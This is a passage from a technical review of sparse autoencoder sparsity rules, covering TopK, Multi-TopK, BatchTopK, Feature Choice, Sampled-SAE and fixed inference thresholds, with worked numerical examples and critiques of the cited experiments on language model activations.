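TopK guarantees k active latents only if at least k scores are positive. In Gao's autoencoders, the k largest scores were almost always positive at reasonable values of k. This is unsurprising because the encoder has no bias term. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about half of the scores are positive when the encoder has zero bias. In a dictionary of 32,768 latents, that would be about 16,000 positive scores for perhaps 32 or 128 slots.

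Chen's team also counted positive scores before and after the selection. They trained TopK autoencoders with about 66,000 latents on Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open language model, at k between 50 and 600. After the selection a token can have at most k active latents, but before it there can be many more positive scores. The choice of count changed the result of their main comparison, which was between TopK and their own training method, which adjusts each latent's bias until the latent activates at a chosen rate. The two methods matched when the team counted only the latents kept by the selection. When they counted every positive score, TopK needed clearly more active latents for the same reconstruction error. So tokens in these autoencoders had more than k positive scores on average, and the limit of k removed the excess, though some individual tokens may still have had fewer than k.

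In TopK training, the gradient passes only through the scores that are kept, so nothing pushes the rejected ones below zero and many of them can remain positive.

Huang and colleagues report that in their TopK autoencoders, which apply a ReLU after the selection, the k-th largest score is often negative when k is large. The ReLU sets negative scores to zero, so a token can have fewer than k active latents. If the three highest scores on a token were 9, 1.2 and −0.3, the token would have two active latents at k = 3.

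They don't say how often this happens at each k. It would be strange in their main setting on ordinary tokens, because fewer than 128 of the 12,288 latents would have a positive score. A strongly negative encoder bias could cause it. So could the inputs to their reliability tests, which are activations averaged over a whole text instead of activations of single tokens. Before selection, a score is a linear function of the activation plus a constant, so the score of an average activation is the average of the token scores. A latent that scores 9 on one token of a text and −1 on the other 19 would therefore score −0.5 on the averaged activation.

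Their own numbers leave the matter open. One analysis at k = 128 covers 37,756 cases of a latent active on a text, which is almost exactly 128 for each of their 295 pairs of texts. Either nearly all of the selected latents had positive scores, or the tally includes selected latents that the ReLU then set to zero. (The same paper is mainly about latents near the cutoff that switch off when someone rewords a text, which a later section covers.)

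"At most k" is the more convenient definition for theory. Hindupur and colleagues describe TopK as a projection whose output is the vector closest to the scores among all vectors with no negative entries and at most k nonzero ones. This explains why the selected latents keep their scores unchanged, since changing one would move the output further from the scores. The projection minimizes distance to the scores, however, while the refined magnitudes bring the reconstruction closest to the activation.

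If k is a maximum, a simple token can use fewer latents than a complex one, which removes some of the weak latents that an exact count would keep. On the complex token, TopK still cuts the latents with scores of 5 and 4.5, even though those scores are positive.

### Five concepts of different size

Hindupur's team directly tested whether one count can suit data of varying complexity. They argue that TopK assumes every concept has the same dimension, meaning the number of independent directions in which it varies. As evidence that this is false for language models, they cite earlier work that found truth represented along a single direction and the days of the week in a two-dimensional plane.

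They generated five clouds of points in a 128-dimensional space, each cloud representing a concept. The clouds had 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions but the same total variance, and the subspace of each smaller cloud lay inside that of the next larger one. They then trained autoencoders with 512 latents on all five clouds together, using ReLU with an L1 penalty, JumpReLU, TopK and their own design, SpaDE. For TopK, they set k to each power of two from 4 to 256.

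TopK used the same number of latents for each cloud, and its error rose with the dimension of the cloud. It explained 80% of a cloud's variance only when k exceeded the cloud's dimension, so a k large enough for the 126-dimensional cloud gave the 6-dimensional one more than 20 times as many latents as it had dimensions. The other three designs adjusted the number of active latents to the cloud, to different degrees, and explained 80% of the variance for nearly all clouds at nearly all settings. When many latents were active at once, however, ReLU and JumpReLU tended to activate the same ones on different clouds.

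The experiment supports the rule "k must exceed the dimension" only approximately, because k took only powers of two and each dimension was two less than a power of two. For the largest cloud, k = 64 was too small and the next value tested was 128, so the change could have come anywhere between them.

Even in the largest cloud, which has 126 dimensions, 64 latents can explain most of the variance. Suppose the dictionary has two latents for each of that cloud's axes, one pointing each way. These 252 latents serve all five clouds, because the smaller spaces lie inside the larger ones. On any point, at most one latent of each pair has a positive score, and that score equals the size of the coordinate, so TopK keeps the largest coordinates. If the points are normally distributed and we ignore the clouds' different centres, the largest 64 of 126 coordinates hold about 93% of the variance, and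 about 40 would be enough for 80%. The trained autoencoders did not reach 80% with 64, so the fixed count cannot be the whole explanation. Training must also have found a worse dictionary than the data allowed.

The clouds are treated unevenly however good the dictionary is. With the hand-built dictionary, 40 slots would explain 80% of the largest cloud, but the 6-dimensional cloud would have only six positive scores to fill them. A ReLU would leave the other 34 slots empty, which "at most k" allows. In the trained dictionaries, the spare slots were mostly full, which causes problems for the magnitudes. If all 256 latents are active at k = 256, their directions can't all be independent, because the space has only 128 dimensions. Infinitely many sets of magnitudes then give the same reconstruction, and least squares can't determine which is correct.

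A second experiment used a small two-layer transformer trained on sentences from an artificial, English-like grammar. The team then trained autoencoders on its activations. The activations for different parts of speech varied in different numbers of dimensions, and TopK needed a different k for each part of speech to bring the error below 5%.

In both experiments, concepts are mutually exclusive, since each point belongs to one cloud and each word to one part of speech. Hindupur and colleagues point out this limitation. A token in real text can contain several features at once, so its complexity depends on the number of features as much as on the dimension of each one. The two-token example describes that case, and the arithmetic works the same way.

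### Changing k after training

TopK only sorts scores and keeps the k largest, so a researcher can train with one k and use another. Gao and colleagues did this to test whether the latents form a "progressive code", in which adding latents in order of magnitude steadily improves the reconstruction.

Reconstruction error fell as more latents were included, up to the k used in training and slightly beyond, then rose substantially. The language model's predictions worsened less than the reconstruction did. Gao's team describe the result as "some sort of overfitting" to k.

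A short calculation shows how this can happen. Let $e$ be the part of the activation that the current latents fail to reconstruct. Adding one more latent with score $s$ and unit direction $d$ changes the squared error by

$$\|e - s\,d\|^2 - \|e\|^2 = s^2 - 2s\,(d \cdot e)$$

So the new latent helps only if the leftover along its direction, $d \cdot e$, is more than half of its score. On the complex token, with perpendicular directions, the fourth latent's score and the leftover along its direction are both 5, so adding it reduces the error by 25. The fifth latent reduces it by another 20.25. Suppose the sixth-highest score is 2 and comes only from overlap with the first five latents. The leftover along its direction is then 0, so adding it increases the error by 4, as does adding each similar latent after it. In training with k = 3, TopK would have cut that latent on this token, and no gradient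 would have pushed its score towards zero.

On a simple token, the useful latents may run out before the third slot, and then every additional latent increases the error, starting with the first. Averaged over many tokens, the error would fall slightly and then rise, as in Gao's result.

This seems to conflict with the digit experiments of Makhzani and Frey, whose best classifier used 75 latents from an autoencoder trained with 25. The difference is probably that a classifier learns its own weight for each latent and can give a useless one a weight near zero, while the decoder adds every latent at its full magnitude.

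ReLU autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty, by contrast, have a code that stays progressive until all positive latents are in use, and all of those latents took part in training. Gao and colleagues found that training a ReLU autoencoder with a weak penalty and applying TopK afterwards was sometimes better than training with a penalty strong enough to reach the same L0 directly. This may be partly because a weaker penalty causes less shrinkage.

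To reduce the overfitting, the team trained on two values of k at once, a method they call Multi-TopK. With $\mathcal{L}(k)$ for the reconstruction error when TopK keeps k latents, the loss in their example is

$$\mathcal{L}(k) + \frac{\mathcal{L}(4k)}{8}$$

Both terms use the same encoder and decoder. With k = 32, the second term also trains the latents ranked 33rd to 128th, at an eighth of the weight. This made the code progressive at every k tested afterwards, but the error at the original k was slightly higher than with plain TopK.

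Take the pair of features with strengths 10 and 4, and suppose that on one token k latents leave room only for the first feature, while 4k latents leave room for both. The loss at k alone would set the first latent's score to 11.2, and the loss at 4k alone would set the two scores to 10 and 4. Minimising the weighted sum gives about 11.1 and 3.7. The second latent now has a usable score when someone raises k, but the first latent fits slightly worse than it could at the original k. In this example the first latent's score also moves a little closer to the true strength of 10, but only because the loss at 4k, which has a weight of one eighth, pulls it there. Gao and colleagues did not test whether Multi-TopK brings magnitudes closer to the features' strengths in a language model.

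Multi-TopK makes it easier to change k after training, but whichever k a researcher picks still applies to every token. Gao and colleagues list this first among the limitations of their method: "TopK forces every token to use exactly k latents, which is likely suboptimal." They suggested constraining the average number of active latents over many tokens instead of the number on each one, which BatchTopK did later the same year.

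## July to December 2024: sharing the budget across a batch

Gao and colleagues suggested constraining the average number of active latents, which takes only a small change to TopK. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) rank the scores of a batch of tokens together and keep the largest, whichever tokens they belong to. They circulated the idea in July, a month after Gao's paper, and their full paper followed in December.

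### One ranking for the whole batch

For a batch of n tokens, one training step goes as follows:

1. Compute the score of every latent on every token.
2. Put all these scores in one list and keep the n × k largest.
3. Set the others to zero and reconstruct each token from the scores it has left.
4. Train on the reconstruction error, plus the extra loss for dead latents that TopK also uses.

Write $s_{ij}$ for the score of latent $j$ on token $i$, and $\tau(X)$ for the (n × k)-th largest score in the batch $X$. Then

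$$z_{ij} = \begin{cases} s_{ij} & \text{if } s_{ij} \ge \tau(X) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

BatchTopK uses TopK's formula with one cutoff per batch instead of one per token. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, defines the rule equivalently as picking the n × k token-latent pairs with the largest total score. The budget k is now the average number of latents kept per token.

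Take the simple and the complex token from the previous section as a batch of two, again with k = 3. The six largest scores are 9, 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4.5, so the simple token gets one latent, the complex token gets five, and the common cutoff is 4.5. With perpendicular directions, as before, the errors are:

| Token | TopK keeps | Squared error | BatchTopK keeps | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
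| Simple | 9, 1.2, 0.9 | 0.34 | 9 | 2.59 |
| Complex | 8, 7, 6 | 45.25 | 8, 7, 6, 5, 4.5 | 0 |

The total falls from 45.59 to 2.59, the lowest that any allocation of six slots can give, but the missing share of the simple token's squared length rises from 0.4% to 3.1%. However, if its weak scores come from overlap with the strong latent rather than from real features, dropping them is an improvement for that token too.

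BatchTopK leaves the surviving scores unchanged, as TopK does, but the common cutoff makes them easier to compare. In the earlier example, one latent scored 0.9 on the simple token and 5 on the complex one, and TopK kept the 0.9 and cut the 5. If both tokens are in the same batch, BatchTopK can't do this, because any cutoff low enough to keep the 0.9 also keeps the 5.

The shared cutoff can also reduce the errors that come from cutting overlapping latents. In the pair with strengths 10 and 4 and a cosine of 0.3, TopK cut the second latent only on crowded tokens, and the first latent's score settled at about 10.6, a compromise. If the cutoff barely moves between batches, a score of 4 clears it on all of these tokens or on none. When it clears the cutoff, the first latent can take its correct value of 10 everywhere. When it doesn't, the first latent's best value is 11.2 everywhere, which overstates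 the feature by 1.2. Refinement would not reveal that error, because 11.2 fits the active set perfectly.

The price is that a token's active set depends on the other tokens in its batch. If the simple token shares a batch with another simple one, with scores of 8, 1.1 and 0.8, the six largest scores are 9, 8, 1.2, 1.1, 0.9 and 0.8, and it keeps three latents instead of one. This matters less in a large batch. With 4,096 tokens, 12,288 latents and k = 32, the cutoff is the 131,072nd largest of about 50 million scores, and a few unusual tokens hardly move it. (After training, a fixed threshold replaces the batch cutoff, which removes the dependence.)

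### Results on GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B

Bussmann and colleagues trained autoencoders on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 small and layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They used one billion tokens of web text, cut into sequences of at most 128 tokens, with a batch size of 4,096 and k set to 16, 32 or 64. The GPT-2 dictionaries had between 3,072 and 24,576 latents, and the Gemma dictionary had 16,384.

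On GPT-2 at k = 32, BatchTopK mostly had lower reconstruction error and lower downstream loss than TopK across the four dictionary sizes. With the dictionary size fixed, it beat TopK at every k on both models. JumpReLU's L0 depends on a penalty, so to compare it with BatchTopK the team searched for penalties that gave an L0 near 16, 32 and 64. BatchTopK did better than JumpReLU on both measures on GPT-2. On Gemma, it had lower reconstruction error at every k but lower downstream loss only at k = 16.

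On the larger model, at k = 32 and 64, BatchTopK had a smaller reconstruction error than JumpReLU but degraded the model's predictions more. This may be because BatchTopK applies the same cutoff to every latent, while JumpReLU learns a threshold for each one, so a latent with small but important values can have a low threshold. The paper doesn't test this explanation. It also doesn't measure whether the magnitudes are accurate, so BatchTopK's better reconstruction could come from better allocation, better directions or better values.

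In the earliest GPT-2 runs, applying the batch rule to an autoencoder trained with TopK worked poorly, and so did applying TopK to one trained with the batch rule. The gain therefore seems to come from how the batch rule shapes the encoder and dictionary during training, not simply from choosing better among an already trained autoencoder's scores.

In practice, the number of latents BatchTopK activates varies from token to token. In the distribution in Bussmann's paper, some tokens activate a single latent and others more than 80. A separate peak at the low end comes from the beginning-of-text token, which starts every sequence and always has the same activation. TopK uses k latents even for this token.

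This token is a good illustration, but it can't account for much of the improvement because it makes up only about one token in 128. If it used 1 latent instead of 32, the other 127 tokens would get an average of about 0.24 more latents each, an increase of less than 1%. If adaptive allocation explains the gain, most of it must come from differences among ordinary tokens.

### Dividing the budget by latent instead

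Ayonrinde (2024), in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, arrived at the same rule in parallel. He treats the budget as a fixed number of token-latent matches to allocate. TopK, which he calls Token Choice, gives every token the same number of matches. Mutual Choice takes the largest scores in the batch with no further constraint, so it is the same as BatchTopK. Feature Choice instead gives each latent a quota of tokens.

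Equal quotas lowered loss recovered by more than 10% compared with unequal ones. Ayonrinde had found that in existing autoencoders a few latents are active very often and most are rarely active, with frequency roughly inversely proportional to rank (Zipf's law). He therefore set the quota of the latent ranked $i$ in proportion to $1/(i + \beta)^\alpha$, with α = 1 and β ≈ 6.8 for GPT-2. He trained with Mutual Choice and then fine-tuned with Feature Choice.

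At layer 6 of GPT-2 small, both methods had better downstream loss than TopK at the same sparsity, and Feature Choice left no dead latents. Its quotas nearly guarantee this, because each latent has tokens reserved for it. The quotas may also produce bad magnitudes, because a latent whose feature is absent from a batch still activates on its highest-scoring tokens to fill its quota, as long as its scores are positive. TopK's problem on simple tokens is similar, but here it affects rare latents.

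Ayonrinde's autoencoder still used about 10 latents on the beginning-of-text token, although one would be enough because that token's activation never changes. Pooling the budget reduces the number of latents used on an easy token, but not to the minimum, because any latent whose score clears the cutoff stays on.

He also reports that his autoencoders tolerate changes in k after training better than TopK ones do. He suggests this is because the number of latents a token keeps already varies from batch to batch during training, which exposes the latents near the cutoff to different budgets.

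All of these rules assume that a larger score means a more useful latent, which Ayonrinde calls the Monotonic Importance Heuristic. He argues informally that a latent with score ε and a unit-length direction can change the loss by at most ε times the length of what remains unexplained. By the formula in the previous section, it can reduce the squared error by at most about twice that, but the possible benefit still shrinks with ε. This argument only covers reconstruction error, and Ayonrinde lists as a limitation that a small value could matter a great deal to the language model's predictions.

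### Long activation vectors win more slots

Without an encoder bias, a longer activation vector raises all of a token's scores in proportion. This leaves TopK's ranking within the token unchanged, but moves the token's scores up when BatchTopK ranks them against those of other tokens.

Suppose token A has scores 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. Token B's centred activation points in the same direction but is three times as long, so its scores are 15, 12, 9, 6 and 3. With k = 3, BatchTopK keeps the six largest scores across the two tokens, which are 15, 12, 9, 6, 5 and 4. Token B gets four latents and token A gets two, although the two activations contain the same features in the same proportions. If the latents' directions are perpendicular, BatchTopK leaves out 25% of A's squared length and less than 2% of B's, whereas TopK would leave out 9% of each.

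This is the right choice for the training loss, because the same relative error adds nine times as much to the loss on B. It may not suit the language model, because most modern transformers, like GPT-2, rescale the residual stream before each layer uses it and so respond mainly to its direction. *Size Doesn't Matter* tested this in Qwen3-8B, an open language model, by swapping either the directions or the lengths of the activations of random pairs of tokens. Swapping the directions changed the model's output distribution 219 times as much as swapping the lengths.

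Rescaling every input to the same length before encoding removes most of the effect, since A and B would then be identical. Gao and Ayonrinde both did this. The first GPT-2 runs with BatchTopK also used rescaled inputs, so long tokens taking more slots can't explain the gain over TopK in those runs. Lengths can still differ somewhat if the encoder also subtracts an offset. With inputs of length 1 and an offset of length 0.5, the resulting vectors can have any length from 0.5 to 1.5.

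Dividing all inputs by one fixed number doesn't help, because B is still three times as long as A. *Gemma Scope* (2024) normalises this way after discarding the beginning-of-text, end-of-text and padding tokens, but its autoencoders use JumpReLU, so its tokens don't compete. If BatchTopK used the same preprocessing, the remaining tokens would still compete on size.

How much dropping the first token helps depends on the model. Many language models produce massive activations, extremely large values in a few entries of the vector on particular tokens. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) tested Gemma 2 2B on one short text and found them only when the input included the beginning-of-text token. *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* (2025) found that in the Pythia models, the full stop's vector also becomes much longer than those of other tokens early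 in training. According to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, leaving out the first position reduces the share of variance along the dominant direction from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share stays at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

Per-token normalisation can also have drawbacks. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, tried it on TopK autoencoders for the protein model ESM3. Dead latents fell from about 75% to about 20%, but the autoencoder captured fewer known biological concepts than one trained on unnormalised inputs. Tokens don't compete with each other in TopK, so this result comes from normalisation itself. Among the language, vision, protein and genomic models the team examined, the length differences that normalisation removes are largest in vision models.

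### Measuring the effect of size

*Size Doesn't Matter* comes closest to measuring how raw size affects a BatchTopK autoencoder. Its baseline has 65,536 latents and k = 80, and was trained on 500 million tokens at layer 18 of Qwen3-8B. The paper compares this baseline with an autoencoder that uses a blended score, which has a learned exponent on length. An exponent of 1 gives the ordinary score, and 0 gives pure cosine similarity. Training could have returned the exponent to 1, but it settled at about 0.26.

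Both autoencoders explained about 77% of the variance. Among latents with no close counterpart in the other dictionary, those in the baseline fired 22 times as often on the longest quarter of tokens as on the shortest quarter, compared with 4.7 times for the modified score. The single latent that best predicted a labelled concept was 66.7% accurate in the baseline and about 81% accurate with the modified score. The baseline did better only on sentiment.

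On the longest quarter of tokens, the baseline's reconstructions were 9.5 times as long as the inputs, the opposite of shrinkage. A plausible explanation is that many poorly aligned latents exceed the common cutoff on a long token, and each adds its inflated score to the sum. But this figure seems inconsistent with the 77%, because an error that large on a quarter of the tokens would make any average over all of them far worse. The two figures probably come from different tokens or different ways of averaging.

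The batch-wide ranking is only part of the cause. The modified score still improved accuracy by 5 to 7 points with per-token TopK, where tokens don't compete for slots. The baseline encoder has a bias and directions of varying length, so its scores can mix up size and alignment even within a token. The 22-fold figure measures how often one group of latents fires, not how many slots the long tokens took from the short ones.

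A comparison in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* suggests that pooling does not make the most important latents less reproducible than they are under TopK. The paper measured what share of the 50 latents whose removal does the most damage reappear after retraining from a different random start. BatchTopK's share was higher than TopK's in six of eight models (33% against 6% in Qwen-2.5-7B, and 17.5% against 5.5% in GPT-2), equal in one, and lower in Gemma 2 2B. Both had far lower shares than a ReLU autoencoder with an L1 penalty, which had at least 95% in every model.

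### The "activation lottery"

In *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs*, Oozeer, Prakash and colleagues (2025) object to competition between latents rather than between tokens. They argue that BatchTopK creates an "activation lottery", in which rare but extremely strong latents crowd out weaker but more consistently informative ones.

Their remedy, Sampled-SAE, adds a selection step before BatchTopK. For each batch, it scores every latent across all the tokens, for example by taking the square root of the sum of its squared encoder scores (the column norm). It keeps the K × ℓ latents with the highest scores, where K is the usual budget and ℓ is a setting, and runs BatchTopK on only those. If ℓ is large enough to keep every latent, the method is the same as ordinary BatchTopK.

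Small values of ℓ leave a batch very few latents. The team used K = 60, so at ℓ = 5 a batch of 4,096 tokens can use only 300 of the 65,536 latents. At ℓ = 1 it can use 60, and every token would have to use all of them to fill the budget. Oozeer and colleagues report that Sampled-SAE has two to three times as many latents active on over 10% of tokens, and they take this as evidence that BatchTopK neglects such latents. But when 300 latents fill an average of 60 slots per token, each latent is active on an average of 20% of the batch, so the method nearly guarantees this result.

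They trained on layer 6 of Pythia-160M, using 25 million tokens of text, and tested how well a simple classifier could detect labelled concepts from a few latents. The table compares BatchTopK with the column norm at ℓ = 5, the best setting by classifier accuracy:

| | BatchTopK | Sampled-SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained variance | 2.5% | 4.7% |
| Accuracy with 1 latent | 67.6% | 74.3% |
| Accuracy with 2 latents | 76.2% | 76.1% |
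| Accuracy with 5 latents | 80.2% | 85.1% |
| Accuracy with 10 latents | 87.6% | 85.6% |

Sampled-SAE was better than BatchTopK with one or five latents, slightly worse with two, and worse with ten. Its reconstruction error was nearly twice as high. It also reduced feature absorption, where one latent takes over part of another's feature. BatchTopK's latents were somewhat easier to explain automatically and more consistent between training runs. These results come from one layer of one small model, and ℓ was chosen using the same accuracy that the table reports, which favours Sampled-SAE.

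The case for the column norm also contains an arithmetic error. Oozeer's team say that it ranks a latent with magnitude 10 on 50% of tokens above one with magnitude 100 on 5%. The averages of the squares are

$$0.5 \times 10^2 = 50, \qquad 0.05 \times 100^2 = 500$$

so the norm of the rare, strong latent is about 3.2 times as large. Averaging the magnitudes without squaring would give a tie, at 5 each. The rare latent would have to be active on fewer than 0.5% of tokens before the column norm ranked it lower, so the rule favours the very latents it is meant to hold back, unless they are extremely rare.

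They also present the squared norm as a separate rule with its own biases, but the two rules always admit the same latents, because neither squaring positive numbers nor adding a constant changes their order. Their results in the classifier test are identical to the last digit, and the small differences elsewhere, such as 0.868 against 0.864 for automatic explanations, can only be noise between runs.

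Even without the error, it isn't clear how a rare latent would crowd out much. A batch of 4,096 tokens with K = 60 has 245,760 slots, and a latent active on 5% of tokens uses about 205 of them, or 0.08%. It would take a great many such latents at once to cause crowding.

An experiment on synthetic data with known features could settle this, and the team started one. They generated 256-dimensional data from 1,024 features, divided into four groups by whether the features were rare or frequent and strong or weak. BatchTopK explained about 99% of the variance, and Sampled-SAE did much worse. The team was still looking for the cause of Sampled-SAE's unstable training and had not yet measured how many features of each group either method recovered.

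We can infer a little about the lottery from the 99% of variance explained. Given the stated strengths and frequencies, the frequent but weak features, which the lottery should crowd out, carry about 3% of the variance. An autoencoder that lost them entirely would explain about 97%, unless other latents reconstructed their contribution. With four times as many features as dimensions, other latents could do that, so BatchTopK may have reached 99% without having a latent for each weak feature.

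## From 2024 on: replacing the batch budget with a fixed threshold

Under BatchTopK, a token's active latents depend on the other tokens in the batch. This hardly matters in a large training batch, but at inference researchers want to know which latents are active on a particular text, and the answer shouldn't depend on what else they process at the same time.

With small or unmixed batches, a token's active latents would depend strongly on the other tokens in the batch. On a batch of one token, BatchTopK is the same as TopK. In a batch made of one document, all the tokens share one budget of active latents, so a passage of complex tokens leaves fewer for the rest. If the text is a conversation that a model is still writing, each new token can switch off latents on earlier tokens, even though the activations of those tokens haven't changed.

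### One cutoff for every token

Bussmann and colleagues therefore use the batch rule only in training. Afterwards they pass a number of batches through the autoencoder, record the smallest positive magnitude in each, and take the average:

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_X\big[\min\{z_{ij}(X) \mid z_{ij}(X) > 0\}\big]$$

The smallest magnitude that BatchTopK keeps in a batch is that batch's cutoff, and θ is the average of these cutoffs across batches. At inference, a JumpReLU replaces the ranking and applies θ as the single threshold for all latents and tokens.

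Two batches with cutoffs of 4.5 and 5.1 give a threshold of θ = 4.8, the average of the two. The first batch contains the simple and complex tokens from the previous section, with k = 3. The table adds a third token with three middling scores and shows what each token keeps under each batch cutoff and under the threshold.

| Token | Scores | Cutoff 4.5 | Cutoff 5.1 | Threshold 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
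| Simple | 9, 1.2, 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Complex | 8, 7, 6, 5, 4.5 | 8, 7, 6, 5, 4.5 | 8, 7, 6 | 8, 7, 6, 5 |
| Middling | 4.7, 4.6, 4.4 | 4.7, 4.6 | none | none |

The complex token had five latents in training and now has four. The middling token has none, so its reconstruction is just the offset $b$. If the directions are perpendicular, this reconstruction loses a squared length of 62.6 that plain TopK would have kept, about three quarters of the simple token's 83.6.

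The fixed threshold leaves the magnitudes of the scores it keeps unchanged, so the 8 stays 8 in every column, but it changes which scores are kept and can change the average number per token. In the batch with a cutoff of 4.5, training kept six scores, but only five are above 4.8. In the other batch, the threshold keeps the same six scores, plus any between 4.8 and 5.1. The average stays at three latents per token if there is one such score and falls to 2.75 if there is none.

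A zero is also easier to interpret with a threshold than with TopK, because it always means that the latent's own score was below θ, whereas a TopK zero may mean only that other latents were stronger. He et al. cite this as an advantage of the thresholds they added to the Llama Scope autoencoders after training with TopK.

### How much the cutoff moves between batches

The average cutoff is a good substitute for the batch cutoffs only if they are all close to it, as they should be with large, well-mixed batches. Suppose that, at a fixed threshold, the number of active latents per token has a mean of 32 and a standard deviation of 20, which is plausible given that Bussmann's tokens used anywhere from one latent to more than 80. For a batch of 4,096 independent tokens, the average number of active latents per token has a standard deviation of 20/√4096, or about 0.31, which is 1% of 32. The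 batch cutoff therefore only has to move far enough to add or remove about 1% of the active latents. For a batch of 128 tokens the figure is 5.5%, and it is higher if the tokens come from one document, because neighbouring tokens resemble each other.

Training code therefore shuffles the activations. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) describes a typical setup, with a buffer of about 500,000 tokens that the code refills whenever training has used half of it. After training BatchTopK autoencoders with k = 32, the researchers computed θ on held-out batches using Bussmann's formula. They list six values, apparently for three random seeds on each of two language models. Three are between 0.783 and 0.787, and three are between 0.741 and 0.743. Retraining from a different seed hardly changes θ, but the two groups differ by more than 5%.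 Differences in activation length can't explain this gap, because the code rescales every input to the same length. So θ depends on the activations used to estimate it, and a value from one model or kind of text may not suit another.

A simpler way to get θ is to keep a running average during training, updated after every batch:

$$\theta \leftarrow (1 - \eta)\,\theta + \eta\,\tau(X)$$

With η = 0.01, a batch from 100 steps earlier still has 37% of the weight of the latest one. This running average needs no extra pass over the data, but θ lags behind if the encoder is still changing, whereas a threshold estimated on held-out batches is computed with the final weights.

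Neither method guarantees an average of exactly k active latents per token. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) trained BatchTopK autoencoders with k = 20 as a baseline and set θ from statistics of the selection during training. On documents from the Pile, which they also used for training, they measured 19.0 active latents per token for Pythia-160M and 19.7 for Gemma 2 2B. The batch rule would give exactly 20 as long as enough scores are positive, so the shortfalls of 5% and 1.5% presumably come from the threshold. They are small, but comparisons of autoencoders at k = 20 should also include their measured L0.

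Llama Scope (He et al.) instead sets θ so that an average of K = 50 latents are active per token across the sample, which amounts to treating the whole sample as one batch. In a dictionary of 32,768 latents, about 0.15% of all scores exceed this threshold.

### Comparing the threshold with the rules used in training

In the earliest GPT-2 runs with BatchTopK, switching to the threshold slightly improved the results. Variation between batch cutoffs could explain this. With cutoffs of 4.5 and 5.1, the first batch keeps a latent with a score of 4.5, while the second would cut one with a score of 4.9. Keeping the 4.9 and dropping the 4.5 leaves the count unchanged and, if the directions are perpendicular, lowers the squared error by 4.9² − 4.5² = 3.76. A fixed threshold avoids keeping a weaker latent in one batch while cutting a stronger one in another. The cutoffs of large batches lie close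 together, so the improvement should be slight, as it was in these runs. However, this was a single set of runs on a small model, and the threshold would also have reduced the error if it let through a few more latents than the batch rule.

Gao and colleagues had already tried thresholds on autoencoders trained with TopK. They varied θ and compared the reconstruction error with that of TopK at the same average number of active latents. The errors matched when this number was below the k used in training, but the threshold did worse above it. The errors nearly matched at every count for autoencoders trained with Multi-TopK, which also trains latents ranked below the k-th, and they also matched for ReLU autoencoders.

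A likely reason for the gap is that, with a threshold, the extra slots go to the largest scores that TopK rejected in training. Suppose someone raises the average from three latents to four on the simple and the complex token. TopK adds the fourth score on each token, 0.5 and 5. A threshold that admits eight latents in total adds the 5 and the 4.5, both on the complex token. Including the 4.5 lowers the squared error by 20.25 if it is the right strength, but raises it by 20.25 if it comes entirely from overlap with latents that are already active. The 0.5 could change the error by only 0.25 either way. Training with k = 3 never corrects such scores, but Multi-TopK does, which would explain why it removes the gap.

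He et al. tested the conversion on a larger scale. They evaluated the 32,768-latent TopK autoencoders for the residual stream at all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, once with TopK and once with a threshold. The two versions had nearly identical L0 and reconstruction error at every layer.

This doesn't conflict with Gao's result, because the two experiments concern different numbers of active latents. He and colleagues set θ so that the average per token equals the training K, while Gao's gap opens when the average exceeds K. He and colleagues didn't test their thresholds at, say, 100 latents per token, where Gao's results predict a loss.

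The conversion also brought no gain. A threshold moves latents from simple tokens to complex ones, which greatly reduced the total error in the two-token example. But in an autoencoder trained with TopK, some of the latents that the threshold adds on complex tokens have scores that training never corrected there, which may cancel the benefit. BatchTopK trains with a varying number of active latents per token from the start. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) supports this explanation. It trained TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders with k of 32, 64 and 128, then varied the number of active latents at inference. BatchTopK's reconstruction kept improving between 128 and 512 latents, beyond any budget used in training. The paper attributes this to the way BatchTopK varies the count from token to token.

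Conversion can also make a magnitude less accurate without changing it. In the earlier pair of features with strengths 10 and 4, TopK kept the second latent on only half of the tokens, and training settled on a compromise score of about 10.6 for the first. If θ is low enough that the second latent now survives on every token, the best value for the first is always 10. The frozen encoder still returns 10.6, so errors that used to average out now all have the same sign. The nearly identical reconstruction errors in Llama Scope suggest that such shifts are small overall, or that better allocation makes up for them. Refining the magnitudes of a converted autoencoder would distinguish these explanations.

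### The active count on other text

TopK and BatchTopK fix the number of active latents and let the cutoff vary with the text. A threshold fixes the cutoff instead, so the average number of active latents can drift away from k on text that differs from the text used to estimate θ. Some of this drift is useful, since more complex text should activate more latents. But the count can also change for reasons unrelated to content, because scores grow with the length of the activation vector. Activations that are 10% longer can have the same effect as lowering θ by 9%. A uniform change in length would not affect which latents BatchTopK selects, because their ranking stays the same. With a fixed threshold, rescaling every input to the same length prevents most of the problem.

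Llama Scope measured the drift on long documents. He and colleagues trained the autoencoders on sequences of at most 1,024 tokens, then tested them on 166 documents, each cut to 8,192 tokens. Although the average L0 rose from 50 to 55, the reconstruction error over the last 1,024 tokens of the documents was 12% higher than on the training data. The documents came from a benchmark for long-context models and not from the training collection, so their length may not be the only cause.

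For the other measurement, the team ran about 4,000 chat histories through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the instruction-tuned version of the model. They applied 64 autoencoders trained on the original model, one of each of two dictionary sizes at every layer. Neither L0 nor downstream loss rose significantly, except in the two autoencoders at the last layer. The team did not investigate this exception. Either a change in activation length at that layer or a change in what the layer represents would be enough to cause it.

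In the chat result, the average stayed at 50 latents per token, but the spread could still have grown, with more tokens having very few active latents and more having very many. The text and the model also changed together, so their effects on the average could have been opposite and cancelled out.

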